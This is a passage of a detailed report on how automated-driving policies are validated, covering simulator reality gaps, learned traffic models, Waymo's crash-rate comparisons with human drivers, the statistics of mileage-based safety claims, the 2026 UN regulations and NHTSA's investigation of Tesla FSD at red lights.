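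Fremont and colleagues traced four of the six unsafe runs to planning, where Apollo typically alternated between yielding and going first. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The pedestrian was a dummy that followed a fixed programme and could not respond to the car, so the experiment did not test how the car interacts with people who react to it.

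### Small cars with real sensors

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems to find out which part of the gap between simulated and real driving causes failures. The tests used a small robot car on indoor tracks with stationary obstacles. One system was an end-to-end network trained on 50 laps of real camera images. The other was a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned around them.

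Each system drove in the real room and in a simulated copy. In some tests, the real car moved through the room while its driving system received simulated images. In others, called mixed-reality tests, the researchers inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane.

| System and track | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated images | Mixed reality |
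|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator both underestimated and overestimated driving performance, even for the same network. The network failed in simulation on a track it could handle in reality, and succeeded in simulation in a room where it failed every time in reality. Differences in sensing caused most of the mismatch. The end-to-end network still failed on the difficult track when it controlled the real car but received simulated images. The modular system no longer failed on the real track when the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles.

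The car's simulated movements were inaccurate too. In left turns, its turning radius was 45 percent too small. In the braking test, its brakes were apparently too weak. It approached about a third more slowly than the real car, so at equal braking strength it should have stopped in less than half the distance, but its stopping distance was only 12 percent shorter.

These are small samples from a toy-sized car among stationary obstacles. They are good evidence that simulated images can reverse a test's result, but they contain no information about how drivers respond to one another.

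### Moving a learned policy to a real vehicle

A policy trained in a simulator has to cope with all the differences between simulation and real driving at once when it first drives a real car. There is little published evidence on how well policies make this transfer. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found only nine that examined the transfer of driving policies. Five studies used transfer methods based on reinforcement learning. The survey left out industrial reports, and companies such as Waymo and Wayve presumably know much more.

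The small-car experiment in effect tested transfer from real to simulated driving. Its end-to-end network, trained on real images, drove the difficult real track without a failure but failed every run on the simulated version. A network trained only on simulated images could just as easily fail on a real road.

*Argus* (2026) trains policies through self-play with simple computer-drawn camera images and then moves them to real-camera driving. The policies receive camera images, the car's own motion, a driving command and the next point on the route, but no map or list of other road users. The main tests used four closed-loop simulators. In one, AlpaSim, the other road users repeated their recorded movements, so tests there can show whether a policy copes with unfamiliar images, but not whether human drivers would respond to it as its training partners did.

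### Does a simulator stay valid when the policy changes?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed RSS, argue that this last problem undermines simulation as proof of safety. Suppose a developer shows that policy A has the same accident rate in the simulator as on the road, to within one accident per billion hours. The developer then replaces it with policy B, which once in 100 million hours does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that human reaction, because policy A never provoked it, so it could be accurate for A and still miss B's crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the policy itself.

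Suppose policy A enters a junction only when the next vehicle is at least seven seconds away, and policy B accepts a gap of four seconds. Recordings of A contain few drivers who had to brake for it. A traffic model fitted to those recordings has to extrapolate how people would respond to B, and those responses largely determine whether B is safe.

The argument is weaker for less strict safety targets. The EU regulation's example is one death per 10 million hours, for which an error of one accident per 100 million hours might be tolerable. But demonstrating even this accuracy would take hundreds of millions of hours of driving. Even a policy that never crashed would have to drive about 300 million hours to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it has fewer than one accident per 100 million hours.

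Waymo's challenge requires entrants to model the automated vehicle separately from the rest of the traffic, so that the traffic model could in principle work with new versions of the driving policy. However, the challenge also scores the automated vehicle on how closely it matches its recorded driving, so it doesn't test how the simulated traffic responds to a car that drives differently.

Another possible reply is to validate the simulator one type of situation at a time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes models for estimating the probability of failure per scenario, and finds that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is always better. Dividing traffic into scenarios helps when policy B meets the same situations as policy A in different proportions. If A fails in 1 of 1,000 blocked-view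 crossings and B meets twice as many of them, a tester can adjust for the difference. Dividing traffic this way helps less if B creates situations that A never did, such as forcing approaching drivers to brake hard.

A mathematical bound on the simulator's error would be a stronger reply. If the real car always stayed within 1 m of its simulated position, a simulated clearance of 4 m from a stationary pedestrian would guarantee at least 3 m in reality. Fremont and colleagues measured the worst deviation between real and simulated drives, counting errors in both position and timing. They simulated each of four track runs five times, with the pedestrian's timing taken from the track. The average was between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. With an error of 5 m, the simulated car would have to stay 7.5 m away to guarantee a real distance of 2.5 m, and none of the seven selected variants came close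 to that distance. Even a tight bound would apply to policy B only if someone had shown that it holds for B's manoeuvres.

The most practical reply combines simulation with a small number of real drives. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, estimate the average of a real measurement F, such as the smallest time to collision in a drive, from n drives that have both a real result F and a simulated result G. They add k further simulations, with results G′, and calculate

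estimate = average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + average of βG′ over the k simulations

The number β sets how much weight the simulator gets. If the simulator is consistently too optimistic, the error appears in both terms and cancels out. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of F

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With 100 pairs, 10,000 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is as precise as one from about 500 real drives. With a correlation of 0.5, it is worth only about 133.

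This method does not require an accurate simulator, but the real measurements must come from the policy under test. A developer who switches from policy A to policy B has to collect new road data with B, though perhaps only a fifth as much as they would need without the simulator. Luo and colleagues also stress that their method estimates averages and that rare, extreme events need separate attention. A hundred real drives will almost certainly contain no serious crash, so a developer can't use them to check whether the simulator predicts crashes.

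The original argument therefore holds up well for crash rates at intersections. It matters less for following distance, because the driver ahead seldom reacts to the car behind, although more drivers will cut in if a policy leaves longer gaps. It hardly matters for speed limits, since a change of policy doesn't alter the posted limits.

### Randomised simulation

Developers can try to compensate for a simulator's inaccuracies by changing the car's mass, brake delay, sensor noise and the other drivers' reaction times from one training drive to the next. The policy then has to work across the whole range of simulated conditions, and developers hope that real conditions fall within it. But if the simulated reaction times run from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the policy has not been trained on a driver who is looking at a phone and takes 3 seconds to react.

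*TerraZero* starts vehicles from random positions instead of recorded ones. It trains a policy on nuPlan's maps and tests it on Waymo's without further training. This is a fair test of whether the policy can handle new road layouts, but the other drivers are still simulated.

### Learned traffic models

Controlling simulated cars with learned models instead of formulas makes traffic more varied and changes how well planners appear to drive. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hagedorn and colleagues replaced nuPlan's standard traffic with a learned model in 2025 and found that the standard traffic had made planners look better than they were. The planners' scores fell by different amounts, so their ranking also changed. In the nuPlan-R benchmark, which also uses learned traffic, learned planners improved relative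 to others.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC* suggests that the scoring explains part of these changes. Some rules compare the planner's path with the recorded human path. That path is harder to follow when learned traffic reacts to the planner, so a planner can lose points for departing from it even if it drives well.

Learned models can also simulate behaviour that is rare in recordings. Lu and colleagues built a model whose users can adjust how much each simulated driver values safety, low speed, gentle acceleration and staying on the road. A tester could use it to fill a junction with less careful drivers. When set to favour low speed, an early version brought 76 percent of the road users to a standstill, but the final version kept them at 95 percent of their recorded speed. Its overall realism score was 0.715, well below SMART-R1's.

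Some developers now train traffic models directly on the realism score, as *RLFTSim* (2026) does with reinforcement learning. This can raise the score but makes it less useful as an independent check. A model could improve on everything Waymo measures and still give way to the wrong car at a junction.

### Generated sensor data

Since simulated images caused most of the failures in the small-car experiment, better images should help. Developers increasingly use world models, networks that generate video of what a car's cameras would see as it moves. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) trains such a model with rewards for visual accuracy and physical plausibility, which a separate vision-language model scores. Fifteen experts in automated driving compared its videos with those of four other systems across 60 scenes. They preferred its videos in 72 to 98 percent of scenes, depending on the competitor.

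Experts can judge reasonably well whether a generated video looks right, but their opinion is weak evidence that a policy would drive the same way in it as in real video. A person may not notice a slight blur on a speed sign that makes a network misread 30 as 80. To check for such differences, researchers would need to feed matching real and generated video to the same policy and compare its actions.

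Mixed reality avoids part of the problem by keeping the real images and adding only the hazard. It matched the real runs most closely in the small-car experiment, with the same number of failures in all four rows of the table. It still requires a real car and a real place to drive, so it can't replace millions of simulated trips.

### Training on failures

A traffic model trained on recordings, like a driving policy trained by imitation, is rarely trained to recover from its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore had a traffic model generate several futures from each recorded starting point. A program marked collisions, driving off the road and traffic violations, and a second network learned to recognise the behaviour that led to them. When the traffic model ran again, this network scored the possible movements at each step and made the better ones more likely.

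With CAT-K, the share of scenes containing a collision fell from 15.7 to 10.8 percent, and the share with a traffic violation fell from 36.5 to 26.6 percent. When the second network learned only from recordings, without the simulated failures, collisions occurred in 19.9 percent of scenes, more than without any correction. The corrected traffic still had collisions in twice as many scenes as the recordings.

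Its realism score also fell, from about 0.76 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues argue that the score rewards matching the recordings even where they led the model to behave strangely. That is plausible, given how often the higher-scoring model crashed. But real drivers run stop signs and follow too closely, and a policy has to cope with them, so better-behaved traffic isn't always a better test.

Failures from real trips include human reactions that the simulator may lack. But they are much rarer than simulated ones, and each shows only how people reacted to the version of the policy that was driving at the time.

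### What the 2026 UN regulations ask for

UN Regulation 185 and the parallel Global Technical Regulation require simulation and other testing methods to be credible, according to AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. This means a manufacturer has to justify its simulation software as well as the results. An earlier United Nations regulation on driver assistance already has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual testing.

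A proposed amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, dated 10 June 2026, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For a junction simulator, a useful statement of scope would include the range of speeds and gaps for which its simulated drivers behave like real ones, and the policy versions that were on the road when the manufacturer made the comparison.

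Authorities may also use simulation for their own checks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission proposal of April 2026 would allow virtual confirmatory tests within the scope and capability of the tools. The statement of scope could therefore determine which situations an authority can test without a real car.

The draft guidance covers simulation credibility in more detail (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). However, it cannot add requirements, and only the regulations are authoritative (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*). It will therefore likely remain up to the manufacturer to justify, and the authority to judge, how closely simulated drivers must match real ones.

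Regulators are considering whether to let simulation replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have proposed an approach modelled on Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a workshop on the subject had not yet agreed on how to define credibility levels, how to treat uncertainty or how large the safety margins should be.

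## Driving and crash data from deployed fleets

Data from real roads does not depend on how closely simulated drivers resemble people. A few studies have measured how automated cars drive in traffic, and these measurements relate directly to gaps, following distances and speeds. Many more studies have counted crashes, but the counts are plentiful only for Waymo, and a count alone does not show what caused each crash.

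### Left turns in Braunschweig

*Comparison of safety and kinematic patterns of automated vehicles turning left* (Junghans, Krauns and colleagues, 2021) uses camera recordings from a junction in Braunschweig, Germany, to compare 27 left turns by an automated research car with 70 by human drivers at about the same times of day. The junction has traffic lights, but oncoming traffic gets a green light in the same phase, so a car turning left has to find a gap, much as it would without lights.

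The main measure was post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving the area where two paths cross and the other vehicle arriving there. The median was 6.35 seconds for the automated car and 1.73 seconds for the human drivers. Among all 1,235 left turns the cameras recorded in front of oncoming traffic, values between 1.5 and 2 seconds were the most common, and values under 1 second were rare.

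The automated car got its wide margin by waiting. It never turned between two oncoming vehicles, and the longest gap it rejected was about 8 seconds. An oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h covers 111 m in that time, which is more than even the strict reading of the EU rule would require for a 3.5-second crossing.

Human drivers accept much shorter gaps. The paper gives medians of 1.54 seconds for accepted gaps and 6.27 seconds for refused ones, but these are almost certainly swapped. In an earlier simulator study that Junghans and colleagues cite, half the drivers accepted a gap of about 5 seconds after refusing one gap, and about 4 seconds after refusing 15. A policy trained to imitate people could learn this impatience.

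The research car was cautious because its sensors had limited range, its developers had capped its acceleration so that the safety driver could react to a fault, and it treated every oncoming lane as occupied if any of them contained a vehicle. These look like hand-written rules in a 2019 prototype, so the study is more useful as a record of human drivers' gaps than as evidence about learned policies.

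### Speed and following distance

Waymo's public safety data cover crashes and mileage but not how often its cars speed or follow too closely, though operators could easily publish those figures. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, as saying of Waymo's cars that "to our knowledge, they don't speed". Teoh studies crash reports and had not measured the cars' speeds.

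When traffic was flowing freely in 2023, about 45 percent of cars on British motorways and about 44 percent on 30 mph roads exceeded the speed limit, according to the Department for Transport's roadside counters. A car that keeps to the limit in these conditions is slower than nearly half the cars around it.

Average headways can mislead. A driver who keeps a 2.5-second headway 90 percent of the time and 0.5 seconds the rest averages 2.3 seconds, which looks better than a driver who always keeps 2 seconds, even though only the first driver is dangerous. A useful comparison therefore has to give the share of time spent below some threshold.

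Following too closely can cause front-to-rear collisions, which are easier to count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, found that these collisions accounted for 31 percent of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements in the areas it covered. Some of those drivers probably left enough room but were looking at a phone.

### Waymo's crashes by type

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. The peer-reviewed study divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 96 percent lower than the human rate.

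Waymo has repeated the comparison as its mileage has grown. The latest update, published on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers divide the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways, by the miles people drove there. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also assume that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which raises the human injury-crash rate by about 47 percent.

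The table shows injury crashes from the latest update on Waymo's safety page, whoever was at fault.

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Sideways, such as lane changes | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
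| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 94 to 98 percent at intersections and 36 to 58 percent for front-to-rear crashes. Intersections account for nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided.

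The intersection figure is the strongest evidence from any fleet that an automated car can handle intersections. But the published table does not separate intersections with traffic lights from those without, so the data don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing gaps well and how much from never running a red light.

The independent study, by Teoh and colleagues, estimated a smaller reduction in crashes. It covered Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024, and included crashes without injuries if they were serious enough for a person to report. Waymo's rate of T-bone and angle crashes, most of which presumably happen at junctions, was 61 percent lower than the human rate, with an interval of 41 to 74 percent. Its rate for all crash types together was 68 percent lower.

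### Who runs into whom

Front-to-rear crashes matter for following distance mainly when the automated car is the one behind. Teoh and colleagues found only two such crashes among Waymo's two-vehicle collisions, or 0.04 per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 91 percent lower, with a wide interval of 63 to 98 percent because there were so few crashes. Other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40 percent below the human one, but the interval includes no difference.

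*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a method that needs no mileage data, so it covers every US operator. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes between human drivers, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1. For automated vehicles, the ratio was 0.12, or about one striking vehicle for every eight struck. Without the largest operator, it was 0.14, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

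A low ratio could also mean that automated cars brake so abruptly that others run into them. An early study, *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017), gave some reason to suspect this. It found that other vehicles hit California test cars from behind about twice as often as they hit conventional cars. The IIHS rates count against this explanation for Waymo's current cars, which are hit no more often per mile than human-driven cars, and perhaps less often.

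Keeping a longer distance from the car ahead can also protect a car from the vehicle behind it. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h when the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², and the automated car takes half a second to respond. To stop in time, the automated car must brake at 4.2 m/s² if the gap is 14 m, but only 2.6 m/s² if it is 28 m. The gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react. Confirming that this explains Waymo's results would require fleet data on how its cars follow and brake.

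Jang also found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in the Braunschweig turns, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. The driverless share was 23 to 46 percent as large, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. A language model sorted the crash reports into types, and a cruder check without the model did not confirm the finding in every version of the analysis. The shares also don't measure how often such crashes happen per mile.

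In collisions where one vehicle turned into another's path, the automated vehicle was standing still when it was hit in 42 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for human-driven vehicles. It may have stopped in a sensible place or an awkward one.

### How many miles a claim needs

If a car has an event, such as a crash, with probability p per mile, the chance of no events in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without an event, its event rate is therefore below 3/n per mile, with 95 percent confidence.

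The table applies this rule to several outcomes. The first two human rates are Waymo's benchmarks, and the third comes from the IIHS data. The last column uses the pace of Waymo's fleet in spring 2026, about 560,000 miles a day.

| To show a rate below | Rate per million miles | Miles without an event | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human injury crashes | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.5 days |
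| Human crashes with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 26 days |
| Human fatal crashes | 0.022 | 136 million | 8 months |
| One death per billion hours | 0.000033 | 90 billion | 440 years |

No large fleet goes that long without an injury, and once there are events, the distance depends on how much safer the fleet is. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) makes the general point that larger differences take fewer miles to establish. Let r be the fleet's rate divided by the human rate, and B the number of events expected of human drivers over the same distance. The fleet has about rB events, with a standard deviation of √(rB). For the shortfall of (1 − r)B to exceed two standard deviations,

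B > 4r / (1 − r)²

To show that its rate of events is lower than the human rate, a fleet with half that rate must drive a distance over which people would have 8 events. A fleet with 80 percent of the human rate must drive a distance over which people would have 80. For crashes with serious injuries, these distances are 38 million and 380 million miles.

In Austin, Waymo had two reportable crashes in 555,000 miles, which Teoh and colleagues report as 3 percent above the human crash rate. With so few crashes, the data are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

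Waymo's cars have driven far enough to compare their rate of serious injuries with that of human drivers. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of at least 85 percent. The evidence on deaths alone is still limited. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance. If none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, the 3/n rule puts its fatal crash rate below half the human rate. If two were fatal, the upper bound on its rate is slightly above the human rate.

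### Does every update restart the count?

In their 2017 paper on RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called it naive to rely on mileage to guarantee safety. They assumed that society would accept automated cars only if they caused a thousandth as many deaths as human drivers, or one per billion hours, and calculated that showing this would take about 30 billion miles. That is an underestimate, because a car that exactly met the target would have a 37 percent chance of causing no deaths over that distance. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take three times as many miles. They also argued that even a one-line code change creates a new system, which would have to drive the whole distance again.

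Fleet experience since then supports their argument for the target they chose, because Waymo would need centuries to test a single software version against it. They also dismissed more modest claims, such as half as many accidents as the average driver, because they thought people would not be satisfied with them and that statistical validation was infeasible. But at today's pace, Waymo's whole fleet can check a new version against the human rate of injury crashes within days, and against the rate of serious injuries within a month or two.

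Results have also stayed fairly steady through updates. A 2017 IIHS study of Google's self-driving cars found a crash rate 64 percent below that of human drivers, close to the 68 percent of 2026, although the software, vehicles and cities had changed. Between Waymo's published data for March and June 2026, the fleet added about 51 million miles. The number of intersection injury crashes rose by 2, while the number expected of human drivers rose by 64.

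This is good evidence that Waymo's process for developing and releasing software works, but it doesn't show that any particular version is safe. Suppose a faulty release made intersection injury crashes ten times as frequent and ran on every car for nine days, or 5 million miles. It would cause about 3 such crashes instead of 0.3, raising the total from 15 to 18, and the reduction would still round to 96 percent. A developer could detect the fault sooner by tracking near-misses and hard braking by other drivers, which are much more frequent than injuries.

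The objection therefore holds for rare failures in a new version. Mileage is evidence of the average safety of past versions, so any claim about the next one has to rely partly on tests before release.

### Tesla, Cruise and driver assistance

Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026. At the average human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had seven or eight injury crashes over that distance, although the rates in Tesla's areas in Texas and Florida may differ. If the robotaxis had none, it would be reasonable to conclude that they injure people less often than human drivers. The expected number of crashes with serious injuries is only 0.4, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a two-in-three chance of having none.

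A proper comparison would also require knowing where those miles were driven and which crashes happened without a safety driver. US law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, which makes it impossible to know how often other companies' driverless vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues add that nearly all the crash descriptions in the federal database were partly redacted, and that companies had withheld a few altogether.

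Results for Waymo may not apply to other companies. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, 12 were T-bone collisions, compared with 11 of Waymo's 64. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, which may explain some of the difference. It also had fewer driverless miles. In an early comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) counted about 750,000 for Cruise and a million for Waymo.

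Driver assistance is even harder to assess. Most federal crash reports for Level 2 systems involve Teslas, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to the number of Teslas on the road than to a higher risk per mile. A human can take over just before a crash, so the crash rate reflects the driver and the system together. If drivers use the system mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, it will look safer than it is.

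### Choosing the human benchmark

The choice of area makes a large difference, especially in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27, a 5.3-fold gap. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from geography. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's gives most weight to the dense city streets where its cars drive.

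Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile, but its result depends on a statistical adjustment. The IIHS comparison is a useful check because it avoids one. Waymo still has 76 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco in that comparison. The reduction for all reportable crashes is only 35 percent, with an interval of about 4 to 58 percent.

The types of road differ too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Both comparisons exclude motorways, so they provide no evidence about following distance at 100 km/h or more. Neither adjusts for the time of day. This may make Waymo look worse, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41 percent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes.

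### Crashes that nobody reports

People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, while companies operating automated cars had to report even trivial contact until the federal rules changed in 2025. Comparisons that ignore this difference can make automated cars look very unsafe. Favarò and colleagues calculated one crash per 42,000 miles for California's automated test cars and one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars, but differences in reporting probably explain much of that gap.

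Waymo raises the human crash figures to account for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, the expected number of intersection injury crashes falls from 404 to about 275, and Waymo's 15 are still 95 percent lower. The expected number of front-to-rear crashes falls from 169 to 115, and Waymo's reduction shrinks from 48 to 23 percent. The true reduction in front-to-rear crashes therefore depends heavily on how many minor ones people don't report.

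Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the count of automated-vehicle crashes. They read the descriptions of all 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. These judgements are subjective, but they were at least consistent with federal records, which mention police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes marked yes and only 16 percent of those marked no.

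### Who wrote the evidence

Waymo employees wrote the 2025 study and maintain the company's safety page. Peer review and public crash reports limit how far they could bias the results, and others have reached similar conclusions. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so modern brakes and driver assistance don't explain the difference.

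The IIHS study is more independent, although it uses Waymo's own mileage figures, and two of its authors have written a methods checklist with Waymo researchers. It also relies on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. In Jang's study, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that read only the descriptions identified only 7 of them. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues may still have missed some cases because they used the descriptions to judge who had struck whom. Jang's ratio of 0.12 avoids this problem because it uses the points of contact.

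Waymo's injury figures are also lower partly because almost half of its vehicles in reportable driverless crashes had nobody inside to injure. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often human and automated crashes cause injuries. The lack of passengers can't explain the lower number of crashes of all severities.

A low crash rate also doesn't show that a system meets the new UN rules, which set the standard of a competent and careful driver. Such a driver would do better than the human average, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out. A system that beats the average by 68 percent could still have crashes that a competent and careful driver would have avoided.

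### How much of this is the learned policy?

A robotaxi's crash rate depends not only on the policy but also on the sensors, the map, the choice of route and the onboard layer that can reject a planned path. Waymo's staff can also advise a car remotely in ambiguous situations. The federal data don't distinguish this advice from remote driving, so nobody outside the company can tell how many difficult junctions a car crossed with human help.

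Suppose that once every million miles a policy proposes a crossing that would cause a crash, and the onboard layer stops 95 percent of these attempts. The fleet then has one such crash per 20 million miles, the same rate as a fleet whose policy makes the mistake once every 20 million miles and has no layer to check it. Passengers would be equally safe in either car, but a developer who copied the first policy without the layer would have 20 times as many of these crashes.

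## Investigations and recalls over traffic-rule violations

Regulators' case files cover traffic violations that crash rates leave out, such as running a red light or passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In the United States, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation publishes a short file whenever it opens a case, usually before it knows the cause.

### How a defect investigation works

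NHTSA collects complaints from vehicle owners, media reports and the crash reports that companies must file. If these point to a possible safety defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for data. The next stage is an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must begin before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). Reaching that stage can be slow. A separate case about Tesla FSD's performance in poor visibility took from October 2024 to March 2026 to get there. A manufacturer can also recall its vehicles voluntarily at any point. For software, a recall usually means the company sends out an update.

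Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency grants or denies the request. If NHTSA doubts that an earlier recall solved the problem, it can open a recall query.

An open investigation does not establish that the software was at fault. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother, and suspicion fell on its self-driving software. Federal investigators then reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

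### Tesla's supervised system at red lights

Case PE25012 covers about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, which a human driver must supervise. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case on 7 October 2025, lists 58 reports of traffic violations, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, four of which caused injuries, a Tesla drove into an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. In at least some of these six, the car seems to have stopped completely and then set off again while the light was still red.

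Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. It understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. Other reports describe cars entering oncoming lanes, trying to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs, or going straight from a turn-only lane.

By 3 December the number of reports had grown to 80, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, shows:

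| Type of report | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 44 | 62 |
| Crash reports from Tesla | 11 | 14 |
| Media reports | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 80 |

Most of the increase came from complaints, and news of the investigation may have prompted some of them, so the increase doesn't show that the cars were getting worse.

The public documents do not establish why the cars went through red lights. A car that stops and then sets off has detected some reason to stop, so it probably did not miss the light altogether. It may have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, or treated the red light like a stop sign. Some drivers complained that the car's display showed the wrong signal, which suggests a perception error. The repeated failures in Joppa suggest a local cause, such as a map error or oddly placed lights. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether the system perceived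 each signal correctly and whether what it perceived conflicted with its map data.

NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had a fair chance to intervene. A car approaching a red light at 50 km/h must start braking 32 m before the line to stop gently, at 3 m/s². A driver who takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 28 m to stop. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake by itself therefore has about a third of a second to decide that it won't. The driver has a little more time when the car sets off from a standstill. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² towards a crossing lane 5 m away, the driver must be braking within 2 seconds.

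For each crash, NHTSA wants a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation, and Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. A company that doesn't answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. Most of the answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for them to 23 February. Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, many of them unrelated to traffic violations because they came from a keyword search. It then expected to analyse about ten incidents a week, so 80 incidents would take two months. The car news site Electrek reported in March that the investigation was still running, and no recall or finding seems to have followed.

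The cause of a fatal crash at an unsignalised intersection is just as unclear. In July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a left-turning car, killing its 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted key fields, and it isn't clear whether the Tesla driver was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. Basic Autopilot isn't designed to stop at stop signs, so if it was in use, it may have worked as intended while the driver failed to brake.

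### Speeding by design and speeding by mistake

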